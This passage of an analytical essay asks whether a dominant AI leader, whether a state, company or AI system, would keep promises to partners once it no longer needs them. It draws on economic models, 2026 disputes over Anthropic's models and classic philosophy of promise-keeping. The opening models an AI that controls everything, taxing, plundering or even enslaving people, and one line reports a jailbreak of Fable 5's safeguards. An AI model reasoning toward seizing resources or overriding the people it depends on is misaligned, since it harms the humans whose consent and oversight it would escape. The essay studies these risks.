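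People would have nowhere to flee if one AI controlled everything or the rivals colluded. Thompson argues that they might still avoid ruin, because the AI would have what the economist Mancur Olson called an "encompassing interest" in their output. If it took everything one year, people would have little reason to produce the next, and it would again get only s. The condition is the same as before, but the prospect of losing production, rather than people, now holds the AI back. Thompson calls the smaller takings a tax. The AI might even limit its own powers, for instance by fixing the tax rate in advance, if this encouraged people to produce more.

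Thompson thinks such an AI would probably be patient enough, since it could keep backups of itself and expect to exist for a very long time. But the condition only prevents plunder and doesn't make the AI pay for anything. In both cases, Thompson assumes that buying zinc at the market price would earn the AI less than s. If buying earned it 10 a year, it would prefer to take 60, however patient it was.

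A harsher tax can be easier to sustain. If the AI could take 90 a year without people fleeing or giving up, stealing everything would gain it only 10 extra, and the required δ would fall from 0.5 to 0.125. An AI could therefore meet the condition without giving people fair terms. Thompson accepts that the same reasoning could lead an AI to enslave people and keep them healthy because healthy slaves produce more.

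People do better in Thompson's last case, although it begins with the least promising situation: the AI has only one chance to take anything and no interest in the future of the people it takes from. Knowing this, they produce only enough for themselves, which leaves almost nothing to steal. If the AI wants more, it has to pay in advance. Let E be what the purchased zinc is worth to it on delivery, β the weight it gives to that later delivery, and I what it could gain immediately by ignoring people and doing something else. It will pay if βE ≥ I, or

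β ≥ I/E.

If E is 50 and I is 30, β must be at least 0.6. People then deliver what they promised, because otherwise the AI would take what little they had. They receive the full price, which they never do when the AI skims or taxes.

This is the most useful of Thompson's cases for an AI leader's partners, since they could refuse to ship chips until they were paid. But it works only if the leader can't force them to produce chips, and it gets them paid for each delivery without giving them any claim on what the leader later does with the chips.

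All three protections fail if the strong party can produce everything itself. In the cases of flight and taxation, self-sufficiency raises s, because the AI can make up for what people stop producing. The required δ is (S − T)/(S − s):

| What the AI gets each year after stealing everything (s) | Required δ |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 0.8 |
| 60 or more | no δ below 1 is enough |

Once s reaches T, an AI that stole does at least as well in every later year as one that held back. Payment in advance fails for a similar reason. If the AI can make zinc more cheaply than it can buy it, I exceeds E, and the AI has no reason to buy.

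Thompson only briefly considers the possibility of a self-sufficient AI, and points out that it would have little reason to steal either. It might still harm people by accident, for instance through pollution, and they could then pay it to stop. But if the AI wanted nothing people had, it is hard to see what they would pay with.

### When the leader can choose among suppliers

Even a leader that still needs chips may not need them from any particular ally. Mohseni's Proposition 8 covers an AI system that depends on something that any of several identical groups of people can supply. Each group names the payoff it requires, and the AI buys from the group that asks for the least. So every group ends up with only its disagreement payoff, which is what it would get without an agreement.

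Suppose two chip-making countries would each get 10 without a deal, and one of them wins the leader's order by asking for 30. The other is left with 10, so it would do better to win the order by asking for 29. The first can then ask for 28, and so on. They stop only at 10, because below that, a country would be better off without the order. The leader would pay 10 however badly it needs the chips, even if it would lose 90% of its income without them.

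If the countries differ only in what they would get without a deal, the winner can do slightly better. For example, if the first country would get 10 without a deal and the second would get 14, the first can ask for almost 14 before the second will undercut it. But the amount it can ask for still depends on how desperate its competitor is, not on how much the leader gains.

This makes comparative advantage and complementary inputs less reassuring for a leader's partners. The leader may need German factories as a group, but if dozens of them can make the same part, each will earn little more than it needs to stay open. The specialised know-how of a firm like ASML is much better protection, at least until someone copies it.

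The suppliers can avoid this result by acting together. Mohseni's example is a coalition that jointly controls the input, so the leader can't buy it elsewhere. To do this, chip-making allies would have to agree on a price and stop each other from making separate deals, although each would be tempted to offer the leader a small discount in return for all of its business.

Competition between leaders would help the suppliers. Mohseni finds that if two AI systems bid for the same people as partners, the share offered to those people rises until the winner gains nothing from having them. Allies courted by both the United States and China might benefit in the same way. But leaders would bid no more than the allies are worth to them, so a leader that could produce 95% as much without them would offer at most 5% of its output. The leaders might also agree not to bid against each other.

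Any leverage belongs to whoever controls the scarce input, not to everyone on the same side. In an example Mohseni solved by computer, a small group that controlled what the AI depended on stayed better off than before AI until the AI was almost independent, even though the AI did not care about them. Everyone else became worse off much earlier unless the AI cared about them. In the running case, the country that makes the chip-printing machines might secure a good deal while allies that had offered only diplomatic support got nothing.

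## How AI leaders have treated partners so far

Every leading state and company in AI still needs its partners. The United States needs foreign chips and chip-making machines, and American AI companies need investors, customers and their own government's permission. Their conduct so far shows how well this dependence protects partners while it lasts.

### The June 2026 cut-off

In April 2026, the American company Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic wanted the makers of important software to fix these flaws before attackers could use them. On 2 June it extended the scheme, Project Glasswing, to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Each had to meet security requirements first. Anthropic also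 offered access to the European Union after weeks of negotiation, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

The US government had agreed to much of this. It approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, as Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was reportedly a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China, and the addition damaged their trust in Anthropic. (SK Telecom, the company named in some reports, said there was no basis for the suspicion.)

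On 9 June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners and Fable 5, the same model with stronger safeguards, to everyone. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way to get past Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June and then to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. The next day the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationalities, so it switched both models off for everyone.

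Anthropic and the White House disagree about how much warning the company had. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. A source familiar with the company told Herrera and Nolan that the demand to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models came without notice. Fortune (2026) reported that White House officials described the order as a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to work with them.

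Both accounts describe American officials talking to American companies. Herrera and Nolan interviewed more than half a dozen people involved and mention no consultation with an allied government. Consultation may still have taken place, but the allies seem to have been surprised. According to *AI takes centre stage at G7* (Bertuzzi, 2026), the order came just as the European Commission was preparing to join Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure supplies of chips and critical minerals.

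Reports conflict on who lost access to what. Techzine reported that some Glasswing members kept the older Mythos Preview, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, learned that it could no longer join. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) states that all European members of the scheme, including ENISA and NATO, were cut off.

Allied governments complained, asked for exceptions and talked about buying elsewhere. The European Commission said such measures should not discriminate against partners (Bertuzzi, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). Britain asked for an exemption, but a source close to President Trump told a newspaper there was "zero chance" of one (The Next Web, *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*). At the G7 summit in France, representatives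 of several governments suggested a "trusted partners" scheme to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, but The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* reported no agreement. President Macron said France wouldn't buy models that someone could switch off overnight (DW, *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns*, 2026), but at the same summit he was looking for a way to get Europeans access to Anthropic's models (Bloomberg, *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models*, 2026).

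Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, took a different view. In Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026), he says nobody had done anything wrong, but countries would be doing something wrong if they didn't diversify afterwards. He had a point. The US government had approved foreign users and, in its 2025 AI Action Plan, urged allies to build on American technology, but neither was a promise of permanent access. The episode is therefore better evidence of how much weight a leader gives its partners' interests than of whether it keeps its promises.

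### Why access came back

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a first group of users. These were more than 100 companies and federal agencies, all based in the United States, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Foreign partners had to wait longer for Mythos 5. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it was still working with the government on their access.

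Lutnick gave his reasons in a letter to Anthropic that Reuters saw. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the company had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic's own account is mostly technical. The company says it trained a new filter that blocked the reported jailbreak more than 99% of the time, and found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws.

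Neither explanation mentions the allies. Britain's request had failed, the trusted-partners scheme had made no progress, and American organisations were the first to get Mythos 5 back. There was also plenty of pressure within the United States, where the shutdown had hit customers too. More than 170 technology executives signed an open letter against the controls, and Trump's attitude reportedly softened after he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at the G7. Allied complaints may have helped in private, but there is no public evidence that they did.

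The US government did much better than the allies. Anthropic promised it early access to future models, staff to work alongside its testers and computing power for its research. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if the company didn't meet its commitments. Bove adds that Anthropic relied heavily on federal contracts and was preparing to sell shares to the public, which would be hard if the government might switch off its products at any time. In the enforcement formula's terms, the government can impose a large c on Anthropic whenever it likes, so it has good reason to expect the company to keep these promises.

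A foreign partner of an American AI company therefore has to rely on both the company and the US government. Suppose there is a 95% chance each year that the company keeps its promise of access and, independently, a 90% chance that the government lets it. The partner then has only about an 86% chance of keeping its access that year. Even a company that badly needs its foreign customers can't do much to improve the odds that the government allows access.

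### Leverage that the allies did not use

The United States depended on its allies throughout the episode. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* notes that Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea all play crucial roles in making chips or chipmaking equipment. In principle, any of them could have threatened to withhold supplies, but the reported responses included no such threat.

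This isn't surprising for a dispute that lasted less than three weeks. If withholding chip-making machines would cost the Netherlands 10 in lost sales, and access to the two models is worth 2 to it, a threat to withhold them is hard to believe. The sanctioners' dilemma makes the threat even less believable. American officials could reasonably expect the allies to do nothing drastic. Anton Leicht, whose advice to middle powers appears above, told Axios in *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) that no other country was close enough to the United States in data centres or chip production to make the administration reconsider.

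The allies' leverage may still have an effect. It could be deterring the US government from something worse, such as ending their access for good, which would leave no event to report. But the episode shows that a leader can need its partners a great deal and still override them on a matter it sees as urgent. Becoming self-sufficient might make little difference to how the leader handles decisions of that size. It would matter more for large promises, where the partners' threats are more credible.

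The damage to America's reputation will probably come slowly. In *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026), Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, said that unilateral control might increase American leverage in the short term but encourage allies to depend less on American AI later. European politicians did call for home-grown models. But the European Commission had already published its plan for technological independence on 3 June, nine days before the order, so the cut-off may have strengthened that effort but did not start it.

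The plan aims partly to triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years. A leader with a yearly discount factor δ of 0.9 gives a loss six years away about half the weight of a loss today, since 0.9⁶ is 0.53. If it also expects to have no use for European customers by then, it gives that loss no weight. So a slow response that worries a leader in an ordinary industry may not worry one that expects to win an AI race before the response takes effect.

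### Carnegie's four scenarios

How much a country suffers from being cut off from advanced AI depends on what else it can use. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, Teddy Tawil and Sam Winter-Levy start from this premise in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, October 2026). They build four scenarios by varying how fast the most advanced AI improves and how large a gap separates it from cheaper substitutes, such as models that anyone can download. They call this gap the "frontier premium".

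Winter-Levy and colleagues consider fast progress with a large gap, which they call "Chokepoint World", the most dangerous combination for America's partners. In this scenario, one company or a few develop systems that others can't easily copy. These companies prevent distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs, and the United States keeps its lead in chips. The US government then has the means and the motive to restrict access. Allies may lobby for a system of tiers, with their government agencies near the top, but the public would lose access to the most powerful models. Winter-Levy and colleagues see early signs of such a regime in the June order and in the limits on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that the government imposed and later removed.

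The other three scenarios, "Tiered Access", "Transform or Die" and "Adopt for Advantage", cover the remaining combinations of speed and gap. The leader's threat to cut a country off from the best models is weak if the gap is small, because the country can switch to something nearly as good. A large gap makes the threat much stronger, although slower progress gives the country more time to find a substitute.

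The gap between American and Chinese AI seems to have been fairly small in 2026. In January, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, put China roughly six months behind the United States in the most advanced AI, Axios reported. The German Marshall Fund cites reports that the best Chinese models can do most of what Fable 5 does but are unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon. Chinese developers also release some of their models for anyone to download. No government can switch off a downloaded copy, so these models are a useful backup for a country that fears a repeat of what happened in June.

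But how much a gap of a few months matters depends on how fast AI is improving. If AI improves in six months by as much as it now does in several years, a country six months behind could be unable to defend its computer networks. Outsiders also can't easily compare models that companies don't release. An AI leader on the way to a decisive strategic advantage would have strong reason to stop selling its best systems, and the gap between publicly available models might then look small until shortly before the leader no longer needed its partners.

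Winter-Levy and colleagues recommend that countries look for a chokepoint of their own, a part of the AI supply chain that the United States can't easily do without. They argue that this helps in almost every scenario, and most in those where AI most threatens a country's position. They cite Taiwan, whose investment in semiconductors in the early 1980s paid off. Such a position takes years to build, so countries that wait to learn which scenario they are in may be too late.

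### Integration or independence

An ally could bind itself more closely to the leader or try to depend on it less. Leicht favours a form of integration. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting the most advanced AI, which for now is largely American, to their governments and economies. Leicht's case also rests on allies supplying the factories and expertise that AI needs to be useful, which would make them valuable to the leader as well as dependent on it.

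Chatham House makes a similar case for many middle powers, recommending that they deliberately align with either the United States or China. It suggests that they concentrate investment in one or two specialist niches and trade those capabilities to AI companies for guaranteed long-term access. In June, Anthropic couldn't have honoured such a guarantee without breaking American law, so an ally would now want to know who would back one.

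The competition economist Cristina Caffarra, who founded the Eurostack Industry Initiative to campaign for European digital infrastructure, wants Europe to move the other way. Caffarra called the Commission's June plan "very feeble" and complained, as quoted by Nolan, that the Commission had weakened its buy-European measures under pressure from Washington. Only about 10% of cloud contracts would carry a strong European sovereignty standard, with the rest open to all suppliers. Caffarra was criticising the Commission rather than answering Leicht, but the implied objection to integration is that every hospital or ministry that comes to rely on American AI gives the US government another service it could switch off.

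The disagreement is about whether integration also makes the leader more dependent on its ally. Suppose the leader currently gains 2 a year from the ally beyond its outside option, and the ally would lose 4 a year without the leader's AI. With δ at 0.9, the leader will keep a promise worth up to 1.8. Closer integration might raise the leader's gain to 5 and the ally's possible loss to 10. The ally would be more exposed, but it could enforce a promise worth up to 4.5. If integration raises only the ally's possible loss, the limit stays at 1.8 and the leader can threaten the ally with a much larger loss.

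Buying AI gives an ally little leverage, because the leader would lose only one customer among many if the ally left. Supplying something scarce gives it far more. Caffarra's worry is therefore most serious for a country that adopts American AI widely and has nothing scarce to offer in return.

Independence would be expensive. Clemens Fuest, president of Germany's ifo Institute, estimates that Europe controls less than 5% of the world's AI infrastructure, compared with 75% for the United States. The Commission's plan calls for about €422 billion of investment over a decade, and the Commission hasn't settled how to pay for it. The German Marshall Fund thinks Europe will probably move national security data gradually to its own systems while businesses keep using American ones. That would at least protect the services a country most needs. Leicht told Axios that Chinese models, especially open-source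 ones, would be an attractive back-up for some uses.

None of this would make a self-sufficient leader keep a promise, but independence can reduce the harm to an ally if the leader breaks it. An ally with its own adequate AI would lose its share of the leader's gains but could keep its hospitals running.

### Microsoft's rights after artificial general intelligence

Microsoft began investing in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in 2019, and received a share of its revenue and rights to use its technology. Those rights covered only technology from before artificial general intelligence (AGI), so the contract allowed OpenAI to stop sharing new technology with Microsoft once it reached AGI. OpenAI defined AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, and its own board would decide when such a system had arrived.

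Microsoft's protection was therefore due to end at about the time OpenAI might stop needing Microsoft, and OpenAI would decide when it had reached AGI. The more valuable the technology became, the more OpenAI could gain by declaring that it had. Microsoft seems to have wanted a firmer definition. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported in 2024 that the two companies had agreed to define AGI as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits for early investors.

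They renegotiated in October 2025, when OpenAI wanted to reorganise its business so that it could raise money more easily, and needed Microsoft's agreement. They changed the terms again in April 2026:

| Terms | Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models | OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 2025 | Covers only technology from before AGI | Cover only technology from before AGI |
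| October 2025 | Runs to 2032 and includes models built after AGI | Continue until an independent panel confirms AGI |
| April 2026 | Runs to 2032, but is no longer exclusive | Continue to 2030 however the technology develops, up to a total cap |

The panel took the final decision on AGI away from OpenAI, which would have profited from declaring it. Under the fixed dates that followed, declaring AGI no longer reduces OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. Microsoft also held about 27% of OpenAI's shares after the 2025 deal, and that claim on profits doesn't lapse when AGI arrives. However, if most of AI's gains come after 2030, Microsoft will have no claim to a cut of the revenue from them and will receive only what its shares bring in.

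Microsoft got these terms while OpenAI still needed its consent and its data centres. If OpenAI had needed neither, it would have had little reason to replace a clause that let it walk away. A state's partners can learn mainly from the timing of this deal, because they don't have courts to enforce their agreements as Microsoft does. Without such courts, a leader could agree to an independent panel today and ignore its ruling later.

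### Anthropic's pledge to pause

AI companies make some promises unilaterally rather than to a partner. In 2023, Anthropic published a safety policy that committed it to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It dropped this commitment in February 2026. The company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone while competitors advanced quickly.

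Anthropic still needed investors, customers, employees and suppliers of computing power when it dropped the pledge. Yet in May it raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, so the decision didn't visibly frighten investors. The valuation had many causes, and investors may even have preferred a company free to keep training. The pledge was meant to protect the public, most of whom had nothing to withhold from Anthropic.

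This case is a poor match for a promise to share revenue with an ally, because Anthropic changed its policy openly, had not made the pledge in exchange for anything, and could argue that pausing alone would achieve little. But it shows that a leader's need for some people does not protect others. A leader could depend heavily on its investors and engineers and still break a promise to a country that neither group cares about.

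According to Time, the new policy provides for a delay if Anthropic judges both that it leads the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. This is a promise about how the company will act once it is ahead and can no longer use its competitors as an excuse. Anthropic decides whether both conditions hold, much as OpenAI's board once had the authority to decide whether AGI had arrived.

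Anthropic has also kept a commitment at considerable cost. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but the company insisted on excluding autonomous weapons and the mass surveillance of Americans. In response, the government ordered federal agencies to stop using the models and labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a designation it had never given an American business. Contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars were at stake, according to DW. Anthropic went to court rather than drop the exclusions.

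Perhaps Anthropic's leaders cared more about those limits than about the pause. Or they may have expected employees and customers to leave if they gave in, in which case the company was protecting relationships it needed. The two motives look the same from the outside, but only the first would still restrain a company that no longer needed employees and customers.

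## Reasons to keep a promise that nobody can enforce

A leader that neither needs nor fears its partners might still pay them, for instance because it thinks breaking its word is wrong. According to step 4 of the collapse argument, no such motive would be strong enough. Whether that is true depends partly on how much paying would cost the leader. If AI makes the leader so rich that it hardly notices the allies' share, even a weak motive might be enough.

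### What a larger share is worth to a very rich leader

In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018), the engineer Eric Drexler argues that great abundance would make greed hardly worthwhile. He measures the value of resources by their logarithm, so each doubling is worth the same. Suppose two parties each hold half of a total of 1, and AI is about to increase the total. If it grows to 1.5 and one party takes 90%, the other ends up with 0.15, down from 0.5. If it grows to 1,000 with the same split, the other gets 100, which is 200 times what it had.

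The greedy party's own calculation changes too. In the table below, ruin means a conflict that costs it everything it gained and leaves it with its original half:

| Total after growth | Value gained by taking half | Value gained by taking 90% | Chance of ruin at which greed stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.99 | 59% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 7.50 | 8% |

After a thousandfold expansion, an 8% risk of ruin is enough to make half the total a better choice than trying to take all of it. Drexler concludes that a party that accounts for this risk should aim for a division the others find reasonably fair.

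But the risk of ruin depends on somebody being able to start the conflict. For a leader with a decisive strategic advantage, that risk is close to zero, and taking 90% is better in both rows. The extra value is the same in both rows, ln(0.9T) − ln(0.5T) = ln 1.8, or about 0.59, whatever the total T. Drexler concedes that the logarithm has this property in a note to his written version, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*.

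The note replies that real people don't value money logarithmically. Someone who lives on $100,000 a year would care a great deal about doubling it, but much less about whether a windfall came to $100 million or $200 million. So the value of a larger share depends on how much a person already has when choosing. That is a good reason to expect a leader to sign a sharing agreement before the expansion, when half of a vast fortune looks almost as good as nearly all of it. It is a weaker reason to expect the leader to pay afterwards, because by then it already has the fortune and would have to give up almost half of it.

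Abundance does shrink the temptation for a leader whose wants can be satisfied. Suppose resources x are worth x/(x + 1), which levels off just below 1. The table compares this with the logarithm and with an open-ended goal, for which every unit is worth as much as the last. Only figures in the same row are comparable:

| Value of resources x | Extra value of 90% over 50% when the total is 2 | When the total is 1,000 |
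|---|---|---|
| ln x | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| x/(x + 1) | 0.14 | 0.0009 |
| x | 0.8 | 400 |

In the middle row, a leader that cares very little about keeping its word can still be willing to give up a very large amount to do so. If keeping its word is worth 0.001 to a leader that holds 90% of the total, it will give up less than 0.01 to keep it when the total is 2, and 427 when the total is 1,000.

The leader still needs a mild conscience to keep its promise. A billionaire who would never miss the $500 he owes a decorator still needs a reason to pay it. Without a motive to pay, a leader will keep the 0.0009 it owes, because a little is more than nothing. A leader whose wants are satisfied is also easy to turn against paying. A grudge against one ally, too slight to have mattered when money was scarce, could be enough to stop the payments.

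Some goals have no natural limit, such as settling as many star systems as possible. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) suggests that after an intelligence explosion, people would spend most of their wealth on such goals because they would soon satisfy their other wants. In one example, a sole ruler with $100 trillion values each additional personal comfort less, but values each additional simulation of itself as much as the last. It spends $400 on comforts, the rest on simulations, and nothing on goods that everyone values. If such a ruler kept a promise to share 40% of its wealth, it would have to give up about 40% of its simulations.

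Forethought is unsure that people will have such preferences. It notes that people today seem to spend a roughly fixed fraction of their resources on moral causes, however much good the money would do. A leader that did the same could keep a promise to share 1% of its resources however rich it became, but it wouldn't keep a promise to share 30%. It might also prefer to spend the 1% on something other than what it had promised.

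A leader competing for status would also still be tempted to break its promise, because status depends on having more than others. Drexler imagines a future in which billionaires build starships and the global poor have only orbital spacecraft. Everyone is rich by today's standards, but the ranking is unchanged. A leader that only wants to stay ahead could share a lot, but one that wants nine times as much as everyone else combined can't give away half, however large the total is. Drexler calls the desire for power over others "problematic" for the argument, and that desire would matter most in a leader that could dominate everyone.

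Promises to share designs or knowledge are easier to keep than most. The design of a new drug, for example, costs almost nothing to copy, and the leader still has it after sharing it. Even a leader with only a slight motive to be honest might therefore keep such a promise to its allies, unless it wanted to keep them dependent.

### Hobbes's answer to the Foole

In *Of Other Laws of Nature*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes answers a "Foole" who thinks it reasonable to break a covenant whenever breaking it pays. The Foole's best case is a breach that brings the winner enough power to ignore what other people think and what they can do, which is very nearly a decisive strategic advantage.

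Hobbes discusses promises where the other side has already done its part, as the allies have once they ship the chips. He judges an act by what a person can foresee, so if it will probably destroy whoever does it, a lucky escape doesn't make it reasonable. He then argues that without a common power over them, people can't survive alone and need confederates to defend them. Anyone who openly says it is reasonable to deceive those who help him can join such a group only if its members make a mistake, and it would be foolish to stake his life on that.

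This argument is sound for someone who needs allies. It also requires that nobody be safe from everybody else, and Hobbes had argued two chapters earlier in *Leviathan* that the weakest can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others. In the terms of the collapse argument, Hobbes denies that b − w and c ever reach zero. He doesn't give the Foole a reason that would still apply if they did.

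The foresight he describes can still protect the allies if the leader is unsure of its own position. Suppose the leader is 95% confident that nobody can hurt it, but otherwise its former partners could do it 100 in harm a year. The expected harm is 5 a year, and with δ at 0.9 the leader will give up as much as 4.5 to avoid it. This protects the allies only until the leader becomes more confident.

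Hobbes also argues that people who win a throne by rebellion teach others to do the same. A president who tells the army that promises bind only the weak may worry that the generals will feel free to break their promises to him or her. But the generals might see a difference between cheating foreigners and cheating their own president.

Hobbes describes a motive for keeping promises that doesn't depend on anyone's power. He thought a few people have a "nobleness or gallantness of courage" that makes them scorn to owe their comfort to a broken promise.

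### Hume on knaves and on the weak

A century later, the philosopher David Hume considered a more careful cheat. Hume's "sensible knave" agrees that honesty is usually the best policy and follows it except when cheating is profitable and does no great harm to society. Hume admits that a knave who wants an argument against this will be hard to convince.

Hume appeals to feelings that most people already have. He says honest people dislike treachery too much for any profit to make up for it, and they value peace of mind and knowing they have acted well. He adds that knaves tend to get caught, because sooner or later they meet a temptation too big to resist. In his view, even those who are never caught have given up their character for "worthless toys and gewgaws".

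The risk of being caught means little to a leader that nobody can punish. The other reasons don't depend on the victim's power. Someone who hates treachery can hate it just as much when the victim is helpless, perhaps more. Hume's remark about toys is close to Drexler's argument, since it suggests that a rich person gives up something valuable by cheating for things they hardly need. But Hume's remark appeals only to a leader that already values its character.

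Hume thought that the love of fame strengthens these feelings. People who want a good reputation get used to seeing their conduct as others see it, and come to respect themselves for it. A ruler might therefore care about a small country's opinion without needing anything from that country. A real winner might still care about criticism, unlike the winner in the Foole's argument.

Hume was much less hopeful about what the weak can claim as a right. In *Of Justice* (1751), he imagines rational creatures who live among humans but are so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thinks humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that justice wouldn't apply to them. They could own nothing, because they would keep their possessions only with our permission.

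Hume argued that justice exists because it is useful, and that it is useful only under certain conditions. It would have no purpose if everyone already had more than they could want, which is why nobody owns the air. It would also have no purpose between parties so unequal that the stronger never suffers for doing as it likes. An AI leader might be that much stronger than its allies without the allies having all they could want. AI could produce more than enough for everyone, but the leader would own it, so the allies couldn't just take what they wanted.

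Unlike Hume's creatures, the chip-making allies were powerful when they made the deal. Hume doesn't discuss parties who become weak after signing. But he writes that the rules of justice depend entirely on people's circumstances and lose their force when those circumstances are reversed. This suggests that the leader's obligation would end once the allies lost their power.

In *Hume on Resentment* (1980), the philosopher Annette Baier reads the passage more charitably. She takes Hume to mean that conventions made by the strong can't be relied on to protect the weak, who resent their position and may be unable to change it. That is a prediction about how the strong behave, not necessarily an excuse for them.

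A leader that acts only out of compassion might help its former partners without giving them what it owes. It would give according to need, so it might send food and medicine to a poor country that had never helped it. It might give nothing to a rich ally that had supplied the chip-printing machines and was owed a large share of AI revenue, because the ally's people would be comfortable without the money.

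Even a sense of humanity can fail to restrain the strong. Hume's example is the Europeans in the Americas, whose superiority tempted them to abandon justice and then humanity. He also writes that men in many countries had reduced women to something like slavery and were strong enough to keep them there, but that women were commonly able to win over individual men and break up the alliance against them. An ally with no power might similarly depend on friends inside the leading country, such as relatives of the ally's emigrants or officials who once worked with the ally's engineers.

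### Parfit's hitchhiker and Gauthier's answer

A person may be unable to make a credible promise even when they would gain by being able to keep it. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines that his car breaks down in a desert at midnight. The only other driver is a stranger, who could take him home. Parfit offers a large reward but can't pay it until they get there. He never does anything he believes will be worse for him, and he can't lie convincingly. Once he is home, paying will be worse for him, so he knows he won't pay. The driver can see this and leaves him in the desert for the night.

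He can't escape by deciding now to pay later, because nobody can decide to do what they already know they won't do. He would have been better off being a trustworthy person who keeps promises even at a loss.

An AI leader that asks for chips on credit is in much the same position as the passenger who promises to pay after the ride. The driver can't make the passenger pay, so the story already assumes a partner who is powerless once payment is due. The driver does have power earlier, when he can leave the passenger behind.

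David Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by agreement*, used this sort of advantage to answer Hobbes's Foole. A "straightforward maximizer" always does whatever serves it best at the time. A "constrained maximizer" is disposed to keep fair agreements, even at a loss, when dealing with others like itself. Gauthier argues that constrained maximizers do better overall because they can make agreements that nobody would make with a straightforward maximizer.

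They do better only if they can recognise one another. Suppose people play Axelrod's game once with a stranger, and a fraction r of them are constrained maximisers. Let p be the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and let q be the chance that one of them mistakes a straightforward maximiser for its own kind. A constrained maximiser's average payoff is

1 + 2rp − (1 − r)q,

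because it gains 2 above the usual 1 when it finds a real partner and loses 1 when a cheat fools it. A straightforward maximiser gets

1 + 4rq,

because it gains 4 each time it fools someone. Being constrained is better when

p/q > (1 + 3r)/(2r).

If half the population is constrained, the constrained members must be at least 2.5 times as likely to recognise a real partner as to mistake a false one for real. That minimum rises to 6.5 times if only a tenth of the population is constrained.

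Nobody can judge a government's sincerity from its face, and the officials who sign an agreement may mean to keep it while their successors don't. Parfit points out that it may be best to look trustworthy without being so, since such a person gets the benefits of trust and can still break the promises that are worth breaking. Only transparency about one's intentions rules this out, and Parfit suggests that cheap and accurate lie detectors might one day provide it.

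Even if partners can see that the leader is disposed to keep its promises, that may not settle what it should do once it no longer needs them. MacIntosh, in *Two Gauthiers?*, separates Gauthier's claim that it is rational to acquire such a disposition from his claim that it is then rational to act on it. Parfit had already attacked the second claim with a story about slavery.

Parfit imagines two people on an island, one of whom has a bomb and always carries out his threats, even when they will hurt him too. He uses them to make the other his slave. The slave can free himself by becoming someone who visibly ignores threats, because threatening him would then be pointless. But if the bomber forgets about this change and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut, the former slave will ignore the threat and both will die. Parfit thinks that refusing would be irrational, although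 it was rational to become someone who would refuse. By the same reasoning, it could be rational for a leader to become trustworthy but irrational for it to keep its promise once it no longer needs its partners.

The allies don't need to settle that argument, because they get the money either way if the leader really is disposed to pay. They do need to know whether the disposition will last. A leader might keep it simply by never reconsidering whether to pay. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* surveys arguments that a rational agent can stick to a plan against its present preferences, including arguments that it can be rational not to reconsider. Not reconsidering might protect a payment too small for anyone to question, but it would hardly protect one of a third of AI revenue.

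Gauthier's reason for keeping the promise still applies after the allies lose their power, because they had something to offer when the leader made it. But it may not cover everything they were promised, since constrained maximisers are bound only by roughly fair terms. If an ally used a monopoly on chip-printing machines to extract an exorbitant share, the leader could feel free to ignore that promise. Gauthier's argument also gives the leader no reason to share with countries that never had anything to offer.

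### Agents who reason alike

Some writers on decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, argue that even a purely selfish passenger should pay. Yudkowsky, in *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, a 2016 reference entry, changes the story so that the passenger will die without a lift, the price is $1,000, and the driver is an expert at reading faces. Yudkowsky compares three theories:

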